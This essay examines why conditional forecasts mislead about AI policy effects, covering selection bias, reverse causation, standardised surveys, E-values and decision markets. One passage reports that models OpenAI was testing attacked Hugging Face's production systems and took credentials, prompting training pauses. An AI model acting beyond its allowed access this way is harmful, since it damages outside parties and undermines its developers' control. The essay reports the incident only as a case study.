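With a ratio of three to one, a forecaster who gave a moderate catastrophe a 50% chance would raise that to 75% on learning that restrictions had passed. This link is far weaker than the one in the shock model, where a pause is about 290 times as likely after a shock, but even a weak link can reverse the sign of a gap. If the chances of a pause in the model are 30% after a shock and 10% otherwise, with everything else the same, the risk is 10.3% with a pause and 8.5% without one. The effect where adopted is −3 points and the selection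 term is +5, so the pause still looks harmful.

The workshop's two figures are weak evidence, partly because so few people answered each question. The definition of the condition also partly guarantees the result. A disaster counted as a moderate catastrophe if it led a head of state, a cabinet member or a similar official of one of the UN Security Council's five permanent members to make a public statement of concern, and incidents that alarm senior officials are naturally the ones that precede regulation. This is also a low bar. The participants thought there was an 80% chance that something would meet it by 2030, so they were picturing something much milder than the shock Opus 5 was referring to. Finally, the 30% and 10% figures are themselves a pair of conditional forecasts. If fast AI progress makes both catastrophes and restrictions more likely, part of the 20-point gap would exist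 even if catastrophes had no influence on legislators.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that shocks do not slow AI development. It models the race to artificial general intelligence as a game in which the winner takes nearly everything. A disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so a higher estimate of that harm cancels out when a player compares leading with following, and the pressure to deploy first remains. Under some beliefs about the players' relative positions, a warning shot even speeds up the race. The exception is a shock severe enough to make players and regulators change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for the harm they cause.

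This argument is about competitors, and Congress isn't one, so it doesn't remove the link between a shock and a law, but it does make the sign of that link less certain. If legislators responded to a shock by racing harder, perhaps because a rival country's system had caused it, then a shock would make a pause less likely. The path would be negative, and the pair of forecasts would make the pause look better than it is.

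### When the harm comes first

In the shock model, the pause and the damage have a common cause. The damage could also cause the pause, and mistaking this for the pause causing the damage is called reverse causation. *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, a chapter of Causal Inference: The Mixtape, discusses the statistician Udny Yule's 1899 study of English poverty. Yule found that where public assistance grew 10 percentage points faster, the number of paupers grew about 7.5 points faster, and he concluded that assistance increased poverty. The chapter points out that he may have had it backwards, since places with more poor people have reason to give more relief.

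Something similar happened in AI development in the summer of 2026. The policy was a company's pause on some of its own training, not a law, but the dates are unusually well documented. On July 11, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, models that OpenAI was testing attacked the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that on July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

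The restrictions came soon afterwards. When OpenAI (2026) took public responsibility on July 21, it said it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, adds that immediately after the incident the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The post also says that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it restarted on August 28.

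On July 10, a forecaster could have given two probabilities that an AI system would break into an outside company that summer, one if OpenAI paused some of its training before September and one if it didn't. A good forecaster would have made the first probability much higher. A naive reader would then have concluded that pausing makes models break into companies. But the pause could not have caused the breach, which came first.

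This matters for FutureSearch's question about the US pause, because the shock that moves Congress might itself be the billion-dollar event. Suppose that in 60% of shocks the damage has already passed $1 billion when Congress votes. The pause cannot change the outcome in those cases. Of the 85% risk without a pause, 60 points are therefore already certain and 25 are avoidable. With the pause, the total risk is 68%, which leaves 8 avoidable points. In the 40% of shocks where the question is still open, the pause cuts the risk from 62.5% to 20%, a reduction of about two-thirds, but the total risk falls by only a fifth. Harm that occurs before the vote therefore distorts the forecasts both by adding to the selection term and by making the policy's effect look smaller than its effect on damage that legislators can still prevent.

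OpenAI's two-week pause seems to have had three causes: the breach, separate evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and rapid progress in the company's internal research. Each is also a reason to expect more harm. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) presents the pause as following the breach, and *Path to Astra* says it came "after" the incident in order to harden the company's training infrastructure. The August 18 post gives the other two reasons, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stressed the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. This account deserves some suspicion, because OpenAI has an interest in appearing to have planned ahead rather than been forced to act. Still, the breach is clearly the main cause only of the immediate restrictions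 in July.

One case like this can show that the mechanism is real, but not how common it is. A company can stop its own training in a day, while a law needs majorities in two chambers and a signature. We would also need to know how many alarming incidents led to no pause.

### Fast progress and competent governments

Rapid internal progress, which OpenAI mentions, could be a common cause of policy and harm even if no disaster has occurred. More capable systems can do more damage, so faster progress probably increases harm. The direction of its effect on policy is harder to determine. Progress may frighten legislators into acting, but it may also raise the commercial and military value of being ahead, so that a pause would sacrifice more and the industry would have more money to oppose one.

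The direction of the bias depends on whether fast AI progress makes a law more or less likely to pass, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, the risk of a disaster is 12% with fast progress and 4% with slow, and the law has no effect on that risk. If the law's chance of passing is 4% with fast progress and 2% with slow, the forecasts are 9.3% with the law and 8.0% without it, so the law appears to raise the risk by 1.4 points before rounding. If those chances of passing are swapped, the forecasts are 6.7% and 8.0%, and the law appears to lower the risk by the same amount. Under the tutorial's rule, a path with an unsigned arrow has no sign, so a forecaster who is unsure how legislators respond to progress can't tell whether the difference between the forecasts overstates or understates the law's effect on risk.

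A policy looks better than it is when competent governments are more likely to adopt it. For example, a government that passes a screening law may also be good at containing outbreaks. Competence makes the law more likely and harm less likely, so the law is associated with less harm even if it has no effect. Suppose 30% of possible governments are competent and face a 3% risk of disaster, while the others face an 8% risk. Suppose also that a law with no effect has a 40% chance of passing under a competent government and a 10% chance under any other. Competent governments then account for 63% of the worlds with the law and 22% of those without it. The forecast risk is 4.8% with the law and 6.9% without it, so the law seems to prevent nearly a third of all disasters.

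The kind of policy probably determines which distortion is larger. A government that wants faster AI development would legislate a pause only for a drastic reason, and most such reasons involve danger. A careful ministry would require incident reporting even in an ordinary year, so the adoption of that requirement is stronger evidence about the ministry than about AI. Conditional forecasts are therefore likely to be too pessimistic about emergency measures and too optimistic about routine ones. This is a guess about typical cases, and both distortions can be present at once. If they happen to cancel, the gap between the two forecasts equals the effect where adopted, but we couldn't tell from the forecasts that this had happened.

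If Congress passed a pause that most people thought impossible, it would probably also be more willing to adopt other measures than they had believed. The estimated effect of the pause would then include the effects of those measures, just as the estimated effect of the API restrictions included those of export controls.

### Deciders who know more than forecasters

So far the missing information has mostly been about events that haven't happened yet, but sometimes the decision-maker already has information that the forecaster lacks. The economist Robin Hanson calls the result "decision selection bias" in slides on betting markets (Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*). If traders think decision-makers will use information the traders lack, conditional prices may imply advice that contradicts the traders' own beliefs.

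His example is a board that must choose whether to keep a chief executive, while traders bet on the company's share price under each choice. If the board knows which choice is better, it keeps the executive only in the states of the world where keeping is better, and dismisses the executive in the others. The price conditional on each choice is then an average over only the states that favour that choice. To advise the board on the basis of what they know, the traders would need the average over all states.

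Causal Inference: The Mixtape gives an example in which ten cancer patients can have surgery or chemotherapy. They would live for 5.6 more years on average if they all had surgery and 5.0 if they all had chemotherapy, so the average effect of surgery is +0.6 years. Suppose a doctor knows how long each patient would live with each treatment and always picks the better one. The five patients who get surgery then live for 7.0 years on average, and the five who get chemotherapy live for 7.4. Comparing the two groups would therefore make surgery appear to shorten life by 0.4 years.

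The same split as before explains this. With chemotherapy, the surgery patients would have lived only 2.6 years, so surgery gave them 4.4 extra years. The selection term is 2.6 − 7.4 = −4.8 years, so the observed difference is 4.4 − 4.8 = −0.4 years. Surgery looks bad because the doctor correctly gives it to the patients who would do worst with chemotherapy.

A decider's knowledge of how dangerous the world would be without the policy affects the selection term, while knowledge of how well the policy would work makes its effect where adopted differ from its average effect. The doctor has both kinds of knowledge. Surgery adds 4.4 years for the patients the doctor selects but would add only 0.6 if patients were chosen at random, so even an accurate measure of its effect on the doctor's own patients would be a poor guide for a less skilled doctor. A study of AI safety rules at the companies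 that chose to adopt them could mislead other companies in the same way.

Hanson thinks the problem is uncommon, and he may be right about chief executives of public companies, whose performance analysts follow closely. But AI developers regularly have important information that forecasters lack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of what it had learned about the model's abilities. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach. The article says this could be the first time a leading AI company has committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

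An outside forecaster could have taken such an unusual decision as evidence of alarming test results and raised their estimate of the chance of a serious AI cyberattack. That inference would have been sound, because by September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. But OpenAI's managers, like the donor who knows what prompted a gift, already had this evidence when they made the decision, so a forecast of higher risk in worlds where they slowed down would have been no reason for them to continue at full speed.

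People can easily exaggerate how much decision-makers know, though. The best-measured case comes from central banking. In theory, an unexpected rise in interest rates should lower economists' growth forecasts. But in US data from 1995 to 2014, those forecasts tended to rise in months when the Federal Reserve set rates higher than markets had expected. Several economists concluded that the Fed has private information, and that forecasters take a rate increase as a sign that it knows the economy is strong.

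Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the “Fed Information Effect”*, argue that the cause was public news. Good economic news, such as a strong employment report, led forecasters to raise their growth estimates and the Fed to raise rates by more than markets expected. When Bauer and Swanson controlled for news released before each announcement, the relationship changed sign, as the theory predicts. They also surveyed the 52 forecasters in the panel, who generally said they either ignored the Fed's announcements or lowered their forecasts after an unexpected rise. The Fed's internal forecasts were almost exactly as accurate as the panel's, so the Fed is unlikely to have had a large informational advantage.

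This is encouraging, because analysts can adjust for a common cause that is public. Bauer and Swanson could do so because they had nearly two decades of rate decisions and a record of the news before each one. No similar record exists for pauses in AI training. The Fed's forecasters also worked mostly from the same data as everyone else, whereas forecasters outside OpenAI could hardly have adjusted for Astra's test results before the company announced them.

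## Changing the question to isolate the effect

Without a long record of past policy decisions, researchers can't adjust AI forecasts the way Bauer and Swanson did, but they can change the question. They can ask forecasters about each background situation separately, or tell them to treat the policy as imposed. If researchers have already collected ordinary conditional forecasts, they can at least calculate how strong a common cause would have to be to explain the gap.

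### Asking within background states

Standardisation takes forecasts made within each background state and averages them, weighting each state by its probability before the decision. Let s be a state, such as "a serious AI incident has happened" or "no serious AI incident has happened". Then

P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(Y | A, s) × P(s),

where the sum covers all the states. The same formula with "not A" gives the risk without the policy, and the effect is the difference. An ordinary conditional forecast is an average of the same within-state forecasts with different weights:

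P(Y | A) = Σ P(Y | A, s) × P(s | A).

P(s | A) is the probability of the state once we learn that the policy has passed. Using P(s) instead removes whatever the policy's adoption reveals about the state. In the pause model, this reduces the weight on a shock from 90% to 3%, and the risk with a pause from 62% to 6.9%.

A survey could follow these steps:

1. Choose a decision date and a few states that will be settled by then, so that every possible world belongs to exactly one state.
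2. Ask each respondent how likely each state is.
3. For each state, ask for the probability of the outcome if the government adopts the policy on that date, and if it does not.
4. Ask how likely adoption is in each state.
5. Apply the formula to each respondent's answers, calculate each respondent's effect, and only then take the median.

The formula doesn't use the adoption probabilities from step 4, but the analyst can use them to reconstruct each respondent's ordinary conditional forecasts and see how much of the gap was due to selection. Taken together, all the answers also imply an overall probability of the outcome, which respondents can compare with the one they would have given directly.

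*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) is a good template for the within-state questions. It reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with economists from the Chicago Fed and several universities between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast growth, employment and other outcomes within each scenario. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the programming jobs that take five days, and in the rapid scenario it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave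 the three scenarios probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%.

The descriptions are concrete and, according to the instructions, cover what AI can do rather than how widely people use it. A respondent could therefore assume rapid progress and still expect regulation to delay its effects. From the answers, Karger and colleagues found that economists' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less from different views of how fast AI would progress. A survey about a pause could likewise show whether two experts disagree about the chance of a shock or about what a pause would achieve after one.

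Group medians are a poor input to the formula. Economists' median forecasts for annual growth in labour productivity by 2030 were 2.0%, 2.5% and 3.2% in the three scenarios. Weighted by the scenarios' average probabilities, these come to 2.4%, but the median forecast with no scenario assumed was 2.0%. The two figures can differ even if every economist was consistent, which is another reason to do the calculation for each respondent first. Karger and colleagues checked individual answers for consistency and let respondents revise them. The survey took respondents eight hours on average, so a policy survey that doubles the number of questions in every state can include only a few states.

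Standardisation compares the policy with its absence *inside* a state, and comparing one state with another brings the selection term back. For example, the median economist expected 55.0% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050 with rapid AI progress and 59.2% with slow progress. Karger and colleagues use this gap to attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI, but they add in a footnote that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from the others in more than AI capabilities, so the gap is not a cleanly identified causal effect.

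### Why the states must come before the policy

We would have to change the economists' scenarios before using them to standardise the effect of a policy, because a policy could affect which scenario occurs. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the survey asked about policies adopted by the end of 2026.

One of the six policies was a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would spend 0.4% of GDP a year on accelerating AI research and infrastructure. The median economist thought it would add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth overall, but 0.2 points if AI progress was rapid. The project is meant to make rapid progress more likely, but the second figure already assumes rapid progress, so it leaves out that part of the effect. The omission may be small here. Without the project, the median growth forecasts were 2.5% overall and 3.0% with rapid progress, so raising the chance of rapid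 progress by 10 points would add only about 0.06 points to growth. The questionnaire also covered how likely each scenario would be with the project in place, which an analyst needs to know to estimate the missing part.

Conditioning on later AI progress could hide the whole effect of a policy meant to slow AI down. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 10% with rapid progress and 2% otherwise, and compute restrictions reduce the chance of rapid progress from 50% to 25% but do nothing else. The restrictions then lower the overall risk from 6% to 4%. But if a survey compared the risk with and without restrictions separately for rapid and slower progress, there would be no difference in either case, and the restrictions would look useless.

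Conditioning on a later event can also create an effect where there is none. Suppose the world is either hazardous or safe, with equal probability, and the chance of a disaster is 20% in the hazardous world and 2% in the safe one. A new rule prevents many small incidents but has no influence on disasters. In the hazardous world it reduces the chance of a small incident from 80% to 40%, and in the safe world from 40% to 5%. If respondents don't know which world they are in, and the survey asks them to assume that an incident has or hasn't happened since the rule took effect, their correct answers are:

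| | Risk of disaster without the rule | Risk of disaster with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| After a small incident | 14% | 18% |
| After no small incident | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Overall | 11% | 11% |

The rule looks harmful in both rows, although it doesn't change the risk of disaster. An incident that happens despite the rule is a worse sign than one that happens without it. A year without an incident is also less reassuring under the rule, because the rule would have prevented most incidents in a safe world anyway. Weighting both columns by the 60% chance of an incident without the rule would make the rule appear to add 3.4 points of risk.

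The background state has to come before the decision, but it can come after the forecast. A question written today can use a shock next spring as a background state if the decision comes in the summer. Naming a fixed date helps, because "before Congress passes the law" has no clear meaning if Congress never passes it.

Even with well-timed states, respondents may infer something from the policy *within* a state. A pause in calm times is so unlikely that a forecaster might suspect an alarm too minor to meet the survey's definition of a shock. Suppose, in the model of the pause, that half of the calm worlds with a pause had such an alarm and a 40% risk, while the other half had the 5% risk that the model assumes. The forecaster would then put the risk for a pause in calm times at 22.5%. Standardisation gives the calm state 97% of the weight, even though a pause is least likely there, so the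 estimated risk would be about 24% with the pause, against 9% without it.

Naming the reason for the policy can reduce this guesswork. The FutureSearch guide includes two forecasts of when the US will lift a restriction on an AI model, one assuming that officials were honestly mistaken and one assuming a genuine risk of foreign access. To estimate the policy's effect, the survey question would have to state the reason in a way that could also be true without the policy. "There is a genuine risk of foreign access" would work, but "foreign access risk caused the restriction" would not, because it can't be true if there is no restriction.

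### Telling forecasters to treat the policy as imposed

A simpler approach is to tell respondents not to draw inferences from the policy's adoption. Karger and colleagues did this in the policy part of their survey, where they asked for the effect of each policy in isolation and told respondents to set aside the conditions, political or otherwise, under which it might be adopted.

The instruction matters for a policy such as a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, which the median economist gave less than a 1% chance of being adopted by the end of 2026. Many respondents thought rapid AI progress would make redistributive policies more likely in the long run, and rapid progress also lowers labour force participation. The median economist estimated that the policy would reduce participation in 2030 by 2 percentage points, with or without rapid progress. If the policy were ten times as likely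 to pass with rapid progress, then given the economists' other forecasts, an ordinary conditional pair would show a fall of about 2.6 points, with the extra 0.6 due to selection.

The economists' reasons suggest that many of them understood the instruction. Their main worries about a basic income were that it would discourage work and that a 15% sales tax to pay for it would slow the economy. Those are claims about the policy's effects, whereas Opus 5 explained its forecast for the pause by describing how a pause would come about. But everyone surveyed got the same instruction, so we can't use the survey to measure how much difference it made.

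The "decision forecasts" that FutureSearch sells apply a similar instruction to an AI forecaster. According to the company, they require four conditions:

- A specific person is deciding. If a committee decides, the forecaster has to think about its members' incentives, and soon starts to reason about what kind of world would lead them to act.
- The decider supplies the context.
- The decision is soon, so that the forecaster doesn't have to predict how the world will change before it.
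- The decision is hard to reverse. If a bill that fails this month is likely to pass next month, the forecast without the bill is partly a forecast with it.

The user then lists the options, such as donating $0, $100 or $1,000. The software prompts the forecaster to imagine being "in the room with the decision maker" and having influence over the decision, and to forecast the outcome under each option as a separate hypothetical. Each forecast covers all later consequences, including other people's reactions. For example, a public grant may attract more donors, so a user who plans to give anonymously can specify that and get a different forecast.

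This wording helps because if an adviser's opinion settles a decision, the decision reveals nothing about the world that the adviser didn't already know. The condition about context also reduces the problem Hanson describes, in which the decider acts on information forecasters lack. These conditions make a causal answer easier to give, but the forecaster must still have correct beliefs about cause and effect. FutureSearch says its approach comes from practice rather than theory.

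A pause passed by Congress doesn't fit the conditions, because hundreds of legislators would decide and a bill that failed in December could return in January. The post acknowledges this in a note about its opening example: "We didn't fix this example." Some other AI governance decisions fit better. A governor deciding whether to sign a bill has a fixed text and a deadline, and decides alone. A chief executive choosing whether to release a model's weights also decides more or less alone, and the release can't be undone.

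The evidence that decision forecasts work is thin. The company calls its AI forecaster "empirically validated", but it has validated the underlying forecaster, not the estimates of effects. The post reports no score for any causal estimate. It relies on the writer's impression, from reading the software's reasoning, that the software advises as well as a great human forecaster. The writer may be right, but the company has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

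### Is this still forecasting?

Molly Hickman of the Forecasting Research Institute makes the more basic objection that someone who tries to hold everything else equal is hardly forecasting any more. A world where only the policy changes can't come about, so no outcome could ever be used to score the forecast. Hickman forecasts by imagining many possible worlds and weighing them by how likely they are. She accepts that when a surprising policy passes, the news shifts weight towards strange worlds, and that this makes a conditional forecast a bad guide to the policy's effect.

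One answer to Hickman's criticism is that imposing a policy doesn't require everything else to stay the same. P(Y | do(A)) leaves the causes *before* the decision as they were and lets everything after it respond. Under a tax on computing, companies might move data centres abroad, and a forecast of the tax's effect should include that. FutureSearch explicitly instructs, "Do not hold everyone else's behavior fixed". The criticism is right about a question that holds everything after the decision fixed, but such a question would be a poor guide to that decision.

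This answer works well for an undecided governor, who could make either choice given the same past, but less well for a pause in calm times. For Congress to pass a pause without a shock, hundreds of people would have to change their minds for no reason the forecaster can name. Question writers can tell respondents to imagine this, but different people will invent different reasons, and some will affect the risk. Hickman's objection therefore applies more strongly to less likely policies.

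Her point about scoring is also partly right. Suppose a forecaster says that a governor's signature would reduce a risk from 5% to 3%. If the governor signs, we can score the 3%, but only as a forecast for the kind of world in which the governor signs. We can't score the 5%, so we can't score the 2-point effect. Scoring many such forecasts wouldn't produce a track record for effects either, unless something like chance decided which policies went ahead.

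Standardisation makes more of the answer checkable. With two states (shock and calm) and two options (pause and no pause), a respondent gives four forecasts of the outcome, one of which will be scored. The probabilities they give for a shock and for adoption can be scored whatever happens. The estimate for a pause in calm times will probably never be tested, so it would be misleading to present it as if the forecaster's past record supported it. It is a judgement about how a policy works, and readers should see the reasoning along with the number.

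### How strong a common cause would have to be

It is too late to ask the biorisk survey's respondents whether they treated the safeguards as imposed, but we can ask what else would have to be true for the safeguards to have no effect. The median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with safeguards, a ratio of 3.1.

A standard tool for this is the E-value, introduced by the statisticians Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele. It is the smallest strength of association that an unmeasured common cause would need, with both the treatment and the outcome, to explain an observed ratio completely. If R is the larger risk divided by the smaller one,

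E = R + √(R × (R − 1)).

For the safeguards, R = 1.25 / 0.4 = 3.125, so E = 3.125 + √(3.125 × 2.125) ≈ 5.7.

To see what this means, suppose the safeguards do nothing and governments are either careless or careful. The risk is 1.25% under a careless government and 5.7 times lower, about 0.22%, under a careful one. Every world without safeguards has a careless government. So do 17.5% of the worlds with safeguards, which makes careless governments 5.7 times as common where there are no safeguards. The forecast with safeguards is then

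0.175 × 1.25% + 0.825 × 0.22% ≈ 0.4%,

which matches the survey, although the whole reduction comes from the governments.

The two associations don't have to be equal. If careless governments are a times as common without safeguards, and b times as dangerous, they can produce a ratio of at most

(a × b) / (a + b − 1).

With a = 4, b would have to be 10.7 to explain the survey's ratio. Each number must be at least 3.1, however large the other is.

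In the earlier example of competent governments and a useless law, less competent governments were 2.1 times as common in worlds without the law and 2.7 times as dangerous, which could produce a ratio of at most 1.5. If a common cause of that size affected the biorisk forecasts, the safeguards would still cut the risk by about half. The calculation covers only common causes that make safeguards look too good, so it leaves out alarm among governments, which makes safeguards look worse than they are.

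E-values mean something different for forecasts than for data. When epidemiologists calculate one for a drug, the common cause is something nobody measured, and they have to judge whether it could plausibly be strong enough to explain the result. In a forecast, the common cause and both of its associations are the respondent's beliefs, so the researcher could ask how much more common careless governments are in the worlds the respondent imagined without safeguards, and how much more dangerous those governments are. A respondent who answers "twice" to both must also believe that the safeguards work, or their forecasts contradict each other. But this only tells us what the respondent believes. Biosecurity experts could all agree that screening DNA orders prevents epidemics and be wrong, and no E-value would reveal the mistake.

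The E-value also has to be calculated from one person's beliefs. The three imaginary experts, who had the same medians as the survey but very different individual reductions, have E-values of 1.8, 1.3 and 99.5. Their median E-value is 1.8, so a weak common cause could explain the typical expert's gap, even though the E-value calculated from the two medians is 5.7. Nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth unless the institute publishes individual answers.

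A high E-value is not reassuring in itself, either. The forecasts for the pause, 62% and 8%, have a ratio of 7.75 and an E-value of about 15. But in the model of the pause, a shock is more than 50 times as common in worlds with a pause as in worlds without one, and it raises the risk about 13-fold. A common cause this strong could produce a ratio of up to 11, which exceeds 7.75. An E-value of 15 would be very impressive in a drug study because associations this strong are rare in medicine, but they are to be expected when Congress would adopt a policy only in an emergency.

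*Machine Learning for Stress Testing* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2026) uses a similar measure, stated in the units of the outcome. Regulators ask banks what they would lose if unemployment followed some path, but hidden causes such as financial conditions can drive both unemployment and losses. If these causes can distort each of two conditional averages by at most c, the true effect lies within 2c of the gap between them. The "breakdown value", the smallest c at which the effect could be zero, is therefore half the gap. For the safeguards it is 0.425 percentage points, so the effect could be zero only if at least one of the two forecasts was off by that much as an estimate of the risk under an imposed decision. Officials may find this easier to judge than an E-value, because they can compare it directly with the 0.4% forecast.

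Wang and colleagues also let c grow with the length of the forecast when the hidden causes persist. By their formula, if a hidden cause keeps 90% of its strength from one month to the next, the allowance for it is 2.2 times as large after a year as after a month. AI policy forecasts often look several years ahead, so an allowance that seems ample for a forecast of next quarter may be too small for a forecast of 2030.

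### From past conditions to future ones

Suppose a survey or a careful study gives us a good estimate of a policy's effect. To use it for a new decision, we must also assume that the effect carries over to the conditions of that decision.

Forastiere, Li and Baccini (2024), in *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions*, work out what this requires, using the Covid-19 pandemic as their example. By autumn 2020, researchers had estimated how much the spring's restrictions had reduced deaths, and governments wanted to know whether the same restrictions would work again. Infections had spread and people's behaviour had changed, so the answer could be different even in the same city. The solution is another form of standardisation, which takes the outcomes observed within each state in the past and weights them by how common each state will be in the future:

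P_future(Y | do(A)) = Σ P_past(Y | A, s) × P_future(s).

A made-up example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose a testing rule prevents 50% of serious accidents with chatbots but only 10% of those with autonomous agents. If, without the rule, chatbots would cause 90% of accidents and agents the rest, the rule prevents 46% of all accidents. If agents would cause 80% a few years later, the rule prevents only 18%, even though its effect on each type of accident is unchanged and the original study was correct.

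Within each state, the past data must meet the usual identifying assumptions. The same state must also lead to the same results in both periods, which Forastiere and colleagues call temporal transportability. This assumption fails if the list of states omits something that changes the policy's effect, such as whether agents have learned to recognise the tests.

We also need the future weights, which analysts can get in two ways. They can model how the states have changed so far and project the trend, which assumes that nothing will disturb it, or they can assume a scenario. Forastiere and colleagues warn that the second method estimates the effect of both adopting the policy and setting the context in which it operates, rather than forecasting the policy's effect. An economist's estimate for retraining support under rapid AI progress is an example. It is useful for contingency planning, but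 a legislator voting today also needs to know how likely rapid progress is.

Earlier policies can change the context. Covid restrictions in the spring affected how many people were still susceptible in the autumn. Similarly, companies that had been through one pause on training might move some of their work abroad before the next, so the second pause would achieve less.

The hardest cases are states that have never occurred. Wang and colleagues suggest calling a result a "scenario simulation" instead of a calibrated prediction if its conditions are too far from past experience, for instance if there are fewer than five independent episodes in the relevant history. In their own simulations, the effective number of episodes was 4.0 under mild economic stress and 2.1 under severe stress, so all of them would count as scenario simulations. A legislated pause on AI training has no American precedent,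 so the within-state terms of the formula have to come entirely from forecasters' judgement.

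## Decision markets and the use of chance

A survey can tell forecasters to treat a policy as imposed but can't reward them for doing so, which a decision market might. A decision market is a set of betting markets, one for each option, whose prices guide the choice between the options. If prices alone determine the choice, the choice seemingly can't reveal anything the traders don't already know, so the difference between two options' prices should estimate the effect of choosing one over the other. Whether this works has been disputed for years, and the most reliable fix to emerge is to make some of the decisions at random.

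Robin Hanson, whose slides describe the board that knows more than the traders, proposed the idea. In *My Best Idea* (2026) he dates his first post about it to April 25, 1996. He published a journal article on it in 1999 and soon began to call government by decision market "futarchy". According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the newsletter of the forecasting site Manifold, citizens would still decide democratically what they want, for instance by choosing a measure of welfare, and the government would follow whichever policies market prices indicate would deliver the most of it.

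### From a dollar to a conditional price

Suppose an agency is deciding whether to require yearly audits of AI developers, and wants to know how likely a serious accident is within two years under each option. (The prices below are invented.) The construction in Hanson's slides, where the decision is a troop movement and the outcome is war, works like this:

1. For $1, the organiser sells a pair of contracts. One pays $1 if the agency requires audits, and the other pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of them will pay, so the organiser can't lose money.
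2. A trader can split each contract again. "$1 if audits" becomes "$1 if audits and an accident" plus "$1 if audits and no accident", and likewise without audits.
3. Traders buy and sell the pieces. Say "audits" trades at 40 cents and "audits and an accident" at 6 cents. The price of an accident conditional on audits is 6/40 = 15%.
4. Without audits, the corresponding prices are 60 cents and 12 cents, which gives 20%.
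5. The agency compares 15% with 20% and requires audits.

Forecasting sites usually get the same result by refunding bets on the option that the agency doesn't take. If a contract that pays $1 for an accident costs p, the expected profit is P(A) × (P(Y | A) − p), because the bet is refunded in worlds without audits. Traders therefore expect to profit by buying when the price is below P(Y | A) and selling when it is above. If the contract pays a quantity such as a company's share price, its price settles at the conditional expectation, which is the average of that quantity over the worlds where the agency takes the option.

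These steps do not remove the selection term. If the agency is more likely to require audits when it has heard about near misses, traders will raise the 15%.

### Price, then news, then decision

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson says the problem arises when new information comes out after traders set the prices, and someone then uses that information to make the decision. He says he considered this from the start, discussed it in a 1999 talk and published remedies in 2006.

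*Decision Selection Bias* suggests remedies meant to keep the decision from resting on information that the prices don't contain. The market can make the decision directly, or people who know what the decision-makers know can trade in it. The organiser can announce the time of the decision just beforehand, use only prices from a short period before it, and pay more for information just before that period, so that traders reveal news that would otherwise arrive later.

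Dynomight argues that letting a market's prices determine a decision doesn't ensure that they measure the decision's effects. His example is the blogger Scott Alexander's proposal to use markets to screen appeals from people he has banned from commenting. Traders would bet on whether he would reinstate someone if he read their appeal, and would get their money back if he didn't read it. Suppose he reads only the appeals priced above 25%, and one trades at 30%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 20% would like to bet against reinstatement. If the trader is wrong, the price will probably stay above 25%, so the bet will go ahead and the trader will lose. If the trader is right, others will probably come to agree, the price will fall below 25% and the bet will be refunded. Sceptics therefore stay away, and the price is too high.

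### The two coins

Dynomight later reduced the argument to a bet on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Each coin has a market, and 24 hours before the markets close, the organiser reveals whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. Once the markets close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and pays $1 per contract if it lands heads. Traders in the other market get their money back.

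Given what everyone knows at the start, coin A has a 60% chance of heads and coin B has a 59% chance. But a trader who buys a coin B contract at price p before the reveal can't lose money. If coin B turns out to always land heads, the contract's price jumps towards $1, the organiser flips coin B, and the trader gains $1 − p. If it turns out to always land tails, the price collapses, the organiser flips coin A instead, and the trader gets p back. It therefore makes sense to pay almost $1 for the contract, even though coin B has only a 59% chance of heads.

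Some risk remains if the market sometimes picks the wrong coin. Hanson allows for this with an error rate, α, which makes the value of a coin B contract

0.59 × (1 − α) / (0.59 × (1 − α) + 0.41 × α).

With α at 5%, this is 96 cents. It falls to the unbiased 59 cents only when α reaches 50%, where the market is no better at choosing a coin than random selection.

Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran the bet as a real market on the site, where people trade with play money. According to the newsletter, coin B soon rose to about 90% and stayed far above coin A, even after another user created extra markets to try to correct the price. By Hanson's formula, 90 cents is the right price if traders expect the market to pick the wrong coin about 14% of the time, though caution or lack of interest would also explain it.

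The experiment shows that ordinary traders notice the incentive and act on it, but not that the market led to a bad choice. After the reveal, the coin with the higher price was the better one, as Dynomight acknowledged. Following the closing price gives heads with probability 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.6 = 83.6%, much better than always flipping coin A. But an official who looked at the market two days early would have seen 90% against 60%, and would have been wrong to read the difference as coin B's advantage.

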